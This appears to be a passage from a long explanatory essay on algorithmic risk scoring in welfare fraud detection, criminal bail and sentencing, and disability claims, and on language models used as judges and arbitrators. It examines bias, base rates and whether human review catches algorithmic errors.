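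De Zwart's main objection was also about purpose. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Smart Check screened only for wrongful grants, so even a perfect version would not have helped these people.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. The Pulitzer Center reports that De Koning had wanted about another year to refine it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

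That failure did little damage compared with Robodebt, and the city discovered it within months. But stopping meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city had found in its own test to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, complained that this was "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times.

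Çapkurt criticises the alderman's reasoning on similar grounds. He stopped the project because bias could not be ruled out with certainty, but it never can be, and she thinks the question is how much bias is acceptable. She was vice-chair of the city's personal-data commission when she wrote, and the commission had approved Smart Check, but she is right that certainty is an impossible standard. A better reason for stopping was that the model had failed at its purpose, because it flagged more people and was hardly more accurate.

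### When wrong claims are rare

At the Participation Council's figure of 3%, even an unbiased model could flag more correct claims than wrong ones. If 300 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and a model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, it flags 240 wrong claims and 970 correct ones.

- It flags 240 of the 300 wrong claims and misses 60.
- It also flags 970 of the 9,700 correct claims.
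- Of the 1,210 claims it flags, 240 are wrong, or about 20%.

Four out of five people this model flags have therefore done nothing wrong. An agency might still be pleased with the model, because 1,210 reviews chosen at random would find only about 36 wrong claims.

The agency could raise the threshold so that fewer honest people are investigated. If the model then flagged 2% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones, it would flag 374 claims, of which nearly half would be wrong. But it would miss 120 wrong claims instead of 60.

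These numbers show why an accuracy figure means little until one knows how rare errors are among the people a model screens. They don't describe Smart Check itself, because the council's 3% referred to fraud, whereas the model screened for mistakes of any kind, which are more common.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait for their first payment, and those who can't cover their bills until then can ask for an advance of up to the amount of that payment. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk before the department pays them. If the score is high enough, a member of staff reviews the request.

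DWP began using the model in 2021–22, after training it on past claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. DWP has also piloted similar models for claims involving self-employment, savings, housing and undeclared partners.

The savings have been small. The Civil Service World article *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years. These came from about 7,000 requests for advances that staff rejected after the model flagged them, at most about £700 per request. In 2024–25 alone, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

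Fraud on advances fell from a possible £100 million a year to between zero and £60 million by 2024–25. But the department had also introduced several other measures, so crediting the model with most of the fall would be wrong.

Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model is three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk claims. The significance of this figure also depends on the base rate. If sampling finds fraud in 2% of requests and the model finds it in 6%, then 94% of the people it flags are honest and may have to wait longer for money they need for rent or food. If the figures are 25% and 75%, only a quarter of the people it flags are honest. The number of requests the model flagged to produce those 7,000 rejections would show which case is closer to the truth.

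### The British fairness analyses

DWP's own tests found that the model affects groups differently. An internal assessment made public in late 2024 had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", according to Big Issue's *Warning after DWP reveals how it uses AI to make decisions*. The barristers' magazine Counsel cites later work by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which listed disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant had a partner. Some of these disparities were in who was referred to staff, and others were in what happened to people after referral. Older claimants and non-UK nationals were among those referred disproportionately often.

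DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) describes its statistical analysis as experimental and weighs the disparities against considerations such as the amount of fraud, the safeguards and how quickly people get their advances. Weighing them is sensible, because a disparity does not by itself prove unfair treatment. If older applicants made more fraudulent requests, an accurate model would refer more of them.

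To find out whether that explains the gap, DWP could have staff review a random sample of requests without seeing the scores, and count the fraud in each age group. DWP can't rely on past referrals for this. If staff used to be more suspicious of foreign claimants, for example, they would have caught a larger share of the fraud among them, and the training data would make foreigners look riskier than they are.

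The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, saw classified information from DWP that convinced it that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. It also accepted that DWP had acted to identify and reduce inequalities. The assurance about nationality is useful, but it does not explain why non-UK nationals are referred more often. Amsterdam's first model didn't use nationality either, and it was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities.

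### Choosing claims for review

In 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing machine learning for a much larger task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to check in its Targeted Case Reviews. A review can lead to a reduced payment or a closed claim. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that the model only helps to select cases and that a member of staff will always make the decision. It adds that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. That saving supports doing reviews but doesn't show that the new model will choose cases better.

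The promise about staff still matters because an official here must find an error before the claimant loses anything, whereas Robodebt turned a mismatch into a debt unless the recipient disproved it. How carefully officials check the cases a computer flags is a separate question.

Critics reply that selection itself does harm. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, argues that reviews put people under stress even when their claims are correct. It also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. IBTimes UK, which reported the figure, does not say what period it covers or what counted as an error, so the figure needs checking against DWP's published management information on these reviews.

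If 21% is about right, nearly four in five reviews find no error, much as in the worked example. That similarity is little evidence of how good the selection is, because a mediocre model screening a group with many errors could produce the same percentage as an excellent one screening a group with few. The 21% figure presumably comes from reviews chosen by the existing methods, so it would be a useful benchmark for the trial. A model that raised it to 40% would find the same number of errors with about half as many reviews. That would benefit honest claimants as well as the Treasury, and it is the best argument for what DWP is doing.

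Big Issue cites research that 200,000 people were wrongly investigated over housing benefit because of poor algorithmic judgement. "Wrongly" may be too harsh if it only means that investigators found nothing, since any system of checks will examine some correct claims. But the number gives an idea of how many people can be burdened by an investigation without appearing in a count of wrongful refusals.

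Claimants may not find out why the model picked them. DWP says it must keep some criteria secret to protect the benefit system, presumably because fraudsters would avoid whatever triggers a review. That is a fair reason to withhold exact thresholds, but a less convincing one for withholding every explanation from someone whose review began because of an out-of-date address, since she can't correct a record she doesn't know about. Amsterdam published the kinds of data its model used, though the pilot was too short to show whether anyone exploited this information.

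European law is useful for assessing DWP's claim that staff make the decisions. EU data-protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to Schufa, a German agency that supplied banks with credit scores. Bank staff formally decided on each loan, but they almost always refused one after a bad score, so the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision.

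According to Çapkurt, this alarmed the Dutch government, whose lawyers advised that using profiling to choose people for extra checks was probably also an automated decision. The Dutch data-protection authority said it was not, provided that agencies met five conditions, including tests for discrimination and meaningful human involvement before anyone suffered consequences. Çapkurt doubts parts of the authority's advice, but thinks Smart Check was probably not an automated decision, because employees had real freedom to dismiss a flag.

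The Schufa ruling does not bind British courts, but DWP could still apply its test by publishing how often staff look at a flagged claim and decide it needs no review. If staff hardly ever decide this, the model is in effect deciding who gets investigated.

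## Risk scores for judges, and whether human review catches errors

Seven years before the Schufa ruling, an American court had to decide how much a risk score may influence a judge who is formally free to ignore it. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the shooting charges under a plea deal that still let the judge consider them.

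The judge also had a report from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to score his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each from 1 to 10. He scored high on all three.

The file included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway in arguing for a sentence. The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years of confinement and five of supervision.

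### What Loomis could check

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis could read the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as an entry recording 12 earlier arrests, and point out any mistakes, but he could not find out how much each answer counted. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether the people COMPAS compared him with came from Wisconsin. Loomis said the program treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women.

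The court held that access to the answers and scores was enough, because Loomis could check the answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. This access helps a defendant catch a clerk's error, such as entering 12 arrests instead of 2, but does little to reveal a fault in the calculation. In Arkansas, a client could have confirmed every answer on her questionnaire without discovering that the software ignored diabetes.

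The secret COMPAS formula may have been simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a weighted sum. A defence lawyer who knew the weights could have recalculated such a score on paper.

### The court's limits and warnings

The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

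These rules are hard to separate in practice. A judge who uses the score to decide that a man can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a permitted use of the score can still lead to the forbidden result.

The court also required every report containing a COMPAS score to carry five warnings.

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
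- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS classifies a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

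The third warning was based partly on an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and measures of fairness can conflict here, as they did in Amsterdam.

Warnings like these may help. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for public bodies, reports emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about a risk score's low accuracy can reduce automation bias. But the Wisconsin warnings contain no accuracy figure. A judge who learns that a score may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4.

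The ruling therefore depends heavily on the judge's discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes this point about both *Loomis* and an earlier Indiana case, in which the court accepted risk scores because trial judges could decide how much weight to give them. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are bad at judging what they would have done if they hadn't seen the score. A better test is to compare many cases with and without a score, and a county in the same state did that.

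### The Dane County trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses an arrested person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying.

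A commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings, makes the decision and may reject the recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers randomly chose half of the hearings, in which the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA. Nobody saw it in the other half. They then followed the cases for two years.

The PSA modestly changed the commissioners' decisions, but outcomes hardly changed. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% otherwise. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. There was also no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

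They suggest two likely explanations. The first is that the PSA was not good at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail seemed to deter only about 5% of those arrested, while the rest would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score could have done little good.

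The trial may have understated the PSA's influence, because the same commissioners handled hearings with and without it. A commissioner who noticed that the PSA gave great weight to earlier missed hearings might have started doing the same in hearings without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual decisions, as this one did, from trials that randomise whole groups of decision-makers. The second design would reduce this carry-over, but it needs many more commissioners than one county has.

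Dane County extended the PSA before it had the final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would supply the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results came four years later and showed no harm, so defendants lost little by the decision, but the county could not have known that at the time.

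### Commissioner alone, commissioner with the score, and score alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the three arrangements using 1,891 of the trial's cases, about 40% of the total. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
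| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioner set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Commissioner set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In this version of the data, commissioners who had not seen the PSA's recommendation matched it about 70% of the time, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead cite 70% as the rate for commissioners who saw it. Seeing the recommendation also left the overall share of people facing cash bail almost unchanged, so any effect was mainly on who had to pay.

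Raw agreement rates are hard to interpret because people may agree with a recommendation they would have reached on their own. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. That rate needs to be compared with the decisions of people who judged the same cases unaided. Counts of how often British officials dismiss a fraud flag need the same comparison, because if officials accept 90% of flags, they might have picked out most of those claims themselves.

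Measuring accuracy was harder. If someone on a signature bond commits a crime, researchers can see that the commissioner made an error. But they cannot observe the opposite error, requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, because that person did not get a signature bond. Any study of judges who jail defendants has the same problem, since researchers see how people behave only if the judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

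Randomisation gets around part of it. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people, and commissioners give 750 of them signature bonds.

- Without the score, 600 of the 750 behave well and 150 offend.
- With the score, 620 behave well and 130 offend.

Let N be the number of people in each half who would behave well on a signature bond. The number of needless bails is then N − 600 without the score and N − 620 with it. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because people were assigned to them at random, so it cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. The score therefore prevented about 20 needless bails and 20 missed offenders.

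In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving commissioners the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error.

No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could only work out a range for how it would have performed. In hearings where the commissioner didn't see the PSA, it recommended bail for 195 people who were given a signature bond instead, and their behaviour is known. It recommended a signature bond for another 89 people, but the commissioner set bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without bail. The assumption most favourable to the PSA is that all 89 bails were needless. Even then, the PSA would have set more needless bails than the commissioner if more than 89 of the 195 behaved well.

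The full method is more elaborate but follows this logic. Used alone, the PSA would have produced substantially more needless bails than the commissioners did, especially for non-white arrestees, with no clear advantage in catching people who went on to offend. Which is preferable depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. Anyone who thinks a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date should prefer the commissioner. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below those thresholds the data didn't show which was better, and they didn't favour the PSA at any value the researchers tried.

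### How people respond to advice

The commissioners resisted the PSA more than research on automation bias might suggest. Some of that research comes from medicine and aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

People can also trust a tool too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared this with over-reliance in an experiment with 1,592 members of the public and a smaller group of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment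 tested responses to wrong information, but not whether people notice when the system leaves something out. Omissions matter for benefit claims, where the error may be a diagnosis that the reviewer was never shown.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two older experiments on predicting reoffending that also found modest effects. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found that people with the advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced wrongful high-risk predictions for both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race.

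Judges have shown similar selectivity in real cases. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Kentucky bail tool meant to increase releases. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and total releases did not rise. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence that officials more generally follow a recommendation when it confirms what they already suspected. A score equally accurate for every group can still lead to unequal decisions if the people using it accept its advice for some groups and reject it for others.

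Judges can also help by overriding risk scores in some cases. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it consistently, because youth predicts reoffending. Judges often overrode it for young defendants. But they also gave black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score.

A recommendation can influence a judge without telling her anything new. Alex Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40%, a larger effect than in Dane County. Albright thinks the recommendations may have protected judges from blame if a defendant they released then committed a crime. This suggests that how much judges follow a score depends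 partly on who will be held responsible.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Frequent disagreement with an algorithm is reassuring only if people disagree in the right cases, and there is good reason to doubt that judges usually do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A machine-learning model could in theory have cut failures, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

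In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in an American city who could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The study included only 62 judges, so that successful group was about six people. Still, comparing them with their colleagues is informative. Both groups looked beyond the score. The better judges picked up facts that mattered, and were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

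This seems to contradict the findings from Dane County, where commissioners made fewer needless bail decisions than the PSA would have. That may be partly because the PSA separated high and low risk poorly there, so commissioners lost little by departing from it. The PSA's performance also varies from place to place. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advised the county to limit its use of the PSA's score for missing court when deciding on services, and to monitor how overrides affect decisions.

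Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They note that in Virginia the tool's influence faded over time. I think they are right about judges, but human review must also catch a score's errors, and a judge can be quite independent of the score without doing so. In Dane County, access to the PSA did not help commissioners tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

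### Veterans' disability claims

Judges decide in public, with a lawyer on each side ready to dispute a score, while disability examiners usually work alone on a file, under pressure to finish it.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI and automation to help with a backlog of about 600,000 disability claims, 80% of which are waiting for evidence. Robert Orifici, a senior technology official there, told a congressional subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that the tools only support that decision, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

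At the same hearing, Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She also said that the automated tools often produce incorrect information, that examiners feel like unpaid software testers, and that the department punishes staff who miss production targets. She is a political opponent of the administration, and the article gives no error rate for the tools. But if she is right about the targets, an examiner who stops to correct the software risks punishment for falling behind.

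In April 2026 the department's inspector general reported on 8,000 automated Pension and Fiduciary Service decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and contained incomplete summaries of the evidence. They don't directly contradict Orifici, who was talking about disability claims, and an incomplete letter can accompany a correct decision. But the omissions can still make a decision harder to contest. Suppose the department accepts that a veteran's injury happened during service but refuses his claim for another reason. If the letter leaves out the first finding, he may spend months trying to prove what the department has already accepted.

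The finding also shows that a general promise of human decisions doesn't guarantee that people check everything the software produces. An employee may decide a claim correctly and never read the letter that the software sends about it. To support its statement, the VA could publish how long examiners spend on each claim and how often they change what the software prepared.

### Software that structures the reasons

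The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits to Americans who can't work, requires examiners to use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for initial decisions. The examiner makes the decision, but eCAT controls the form of the explanation (Talbert, 2026, *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*).

1. The program takes the examiner through the five steps that the regulations require, which include how severe the condition is and whether the claimant could still do her old job or another one.
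2. At each step it shows certain screens and options, and the examiner must fill in certain fields.
3. It turns the answers into a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation.
4. If the claimant appeals, this document becomes a key part of the record that judges review.

A judge may therefore never see an argument that the screens leave no room for. The explanation would look complete, and nothing in it would show that the software had discouraged the examiner from reasoning another way.

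Talbert's main example is a change in eCAT version 9.0, which stopped examiners from using one of the agency's rules, Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, to direct a decision. The agency changed the software without changing the regulation, which he sees as policymaking without public notice. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the agency's stated aim was to prevent examiners from using the rule inadvertently, and software that blocks a common legal mistake is useful. He also doesn't report how many claims eCAT decided differently than an unaided examiner would have.

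His second example is stronger. US immigration authorities used a risk tool that could recommend releasing a detainee, but later removed that option. One study estimated that this halved releases, even though officials still made the decisions.

Talbert would require public consultation only for major changes to mandatory software that both limits the legal arguments an official can use and shapes the record that courts see. This is a sensible limit. Arkansas lost in court because it had not properly announced a new way of setting care hours, and an agency shouldn't be able to avoid that duty by putting a new rule in a drop-down menu.

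### What a reviewer needs

Most obviously, reviewers need time to catch errors, though the trials above did not test this. An examiner with 15 minutes for a claim and 300 pages of medical records has three seconds a page. She will probably read the software's summary instead, so she can't notice what it left out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends workloads that leave time for deliberation, which is difficult for an agency that is losing examiners but keeping its production targets.

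The reviewer also needs independent information. Someone who sees only the facts that the system used can catch an obvious miscalculation, but is otherwise likely to apply those facts less consistently than the system does. An assessor who has visited a client's home, or a judge who has read the details of a violent charge, may have information that the system lacks. The same work recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's result. A caseworker who has already written that a claimant qualifies will notice if the system's result is different, and the agency gets a record of her unaided judgement.

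Human review may also work better when the system is visibly imperfect. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. This suggests that reviewers may pay less attention as a system improves.

Formal authority to override a tool is not enough if people can't use it in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises Amsterdam's caseworkers on benefit claims. The city's register says the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation worried that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify any disagreement in a written report, which quality-control staff would then check. Nobody had measured whether this happens.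 But where such a rule exists, disagreeing with the tool takes more work than agreeing. Requiring a short reason for agreement too would reduce the difference.

Zerilli and colleagues make a serious argument against giving reviewers this authority. They think that where a system performs substantially better than people, operators should be barred from changing its results, because the changes will make those results worse. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it supports this. However, an agency can use the argument only after showing that its system is better. The PSA did not pass that test in Dane County, and nobody has published such a comparison for Australia's aged-care algorithm, whose results assessors can no longer change.

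Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. In one experiment, lay people predicted reoffending relatively well when they learned the right answer after each guess. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. Judges get slow, one-sided feedback. They may hear that someone they released went on to commit a crime, but never that someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble, which gives them a reason to become harsher.

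A benefits agency can do better than a court here. It can take a random sample of claims, including those where the examiner agreed with the software, and have a second examiner decide them from scratch. It can then tell the first examiner what she missed.

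## Language models as judges and arbitrators

A language model can give a judge the ruling itself, with reasons, whereas COMPAS gives her only a number to consider. People tend to discuss four quite different uses of language models together.

- Summarising a file. The model condenses 600 pages of letters and invoices, and the judge reads the summary alongside the originals.
- Drafting reasons. The judge decides who wins, and the model writes an explanation for her to edit.
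- Recommending an outcome. The model proposes who should win and why, and the judge may disagree.
- Issuing a ruling. The model's result takes effect without anyone approving it.

Of a model's summaries, draft reasons, recommendations and decisions, only the decisions are binding, but the other three can overlap. If a summary omits the letter in which a client approved extra building work, the omission may settle who pays for that work. A judge who asks for draft reasons before she has made up her mind is asking for a recommendation. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a model helps to write while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Whether the judge has kept control depends on what she had decided before she saw the draft.

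### What courts allow

Official guidance mostly permits judges to use AI to summarise text and forbids or discourages using it to decide cases. Guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in 2025 lists summarising as a potentially useful task and recommends against using AI for legal research or analysis. The American federal courts' interim guidance, also from 2025, lets judges experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it.

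American judges already do some of what the English guidance discourages. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), 22.4% of the federal judges surveyed said they used AI at least weekly. Their most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. More of them, 39.8%, said others in their chambers used AI for research. Staff use of AI can go wrong without the judge knowing. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings with serious errors after their staff had used AI to help prepare them.

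China has built AI into its courts more systematically. In December 2022, its Supreme People's Court issued rules that call for using AI throughout the courts' work, including to help draft documents. The rules also bar AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its results only for reference and may decline to use it. In 2024, a court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a language model to assist with everything from filing to drafting the judgment.

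The rules formally leave a Chinese judge as free to reject AI output as an American judge is to reject a COMPAS score, but they also encourage courts to use AI to flag judgments that deviate from those in similar cases. A judge who knows that a departure will trigger a warning has a reason to follow the usual result even when her case is unusual.

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that it had no project to build a robot judge and no ambition to start one. The often repeated story that Estonia had built one dates from 2019 and describes a system that would decide claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article on AI and judges, still repeats it as fact. The ministry had been looking at automating procedural steps, such as orders for payment, which a creditor can get if the debtor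 doesn't contest the debt. Software can handle much of that with fixed rules because the court has no dispute to settle.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body, has put the third use into practice. It runs arbitrations, in which the parties agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling instead of going to court. In November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone. It had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The National Law Review gave the limit for these claims as $25,000. The AAA has since extended the system to commercial cases, for which construction awards may be a poorer guide.

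The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its *AI Arbitrator* web page describe the process.

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses but the contract requires AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary arbitrator.
2. The parties take turns to submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
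3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law. The parties correct these summaries and comment on a broader account of the case.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator to edit, then analyses each one, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs it.

Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", while according to the web page, the AI does not decide cases on its own. Both descriptions are accurate, since the draft has no effect until the arbitrator signs it. It is harder to determine how much the arbitrator contributes. She works through the AI's account of the issues and its analysis before she sees the draft, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The rules do not require her to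 record her own view first.

The parties can catch a mistake in the summaries, but they never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. Suppose the AI correctly summarises a clause requiring written approval for extra work, then overlooks an email giving that approval. Only the arbitrator can catch that error. After the award, she may correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but may not reconsider the decision. American courts rarely overturn an arbitral award merely because it is wrong.

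A party also cannot easily find out whether the arbitrator used her own judgment. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call her or any AAA employee to testify, and neither she nor the AAA can be held liable. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which involved an ordinary arbitration, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. The AAA could settle much of the doubt about its AI cases by publishing how often arbitrators change who wins or how much is awarded.

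It would also help if somebody other than the AI chose the arbitrator. The rules have the AI pick her from the AAA's roster but don't state the criteria. A party can have her removed by objecting on grounds such as bias, but the AI then picks the replacement.

The AAA promotes the system as faster and cheaper. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA claims that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. The AAA's web page now says early results show the process is 20–25% faster, with cost savings of at least 35%. Those results probably rest on few cases, because the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026). Drafting did not account for most of the delay, since even without extensions or a counterclaim, the deadlines in the rules allow about eight weeks before the parties begin commenting on the summaries.

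### Judges, students and GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case was a simulated appeal based on a real prosecution at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent or contrary to it. About eight judges decided each version.

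Like law students before it, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent and not by sympathy. The judges gave less weight to precedent and more to how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They told it to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but it still treated the sympathetic details as legally irrelevant. Their summary for a Columbia Law School blog concludes that this formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, since further training might change the behaviour without changing the architecture. Claude, a language model, drafted the summary, and the two scholars only lightly edited it.

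*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two.

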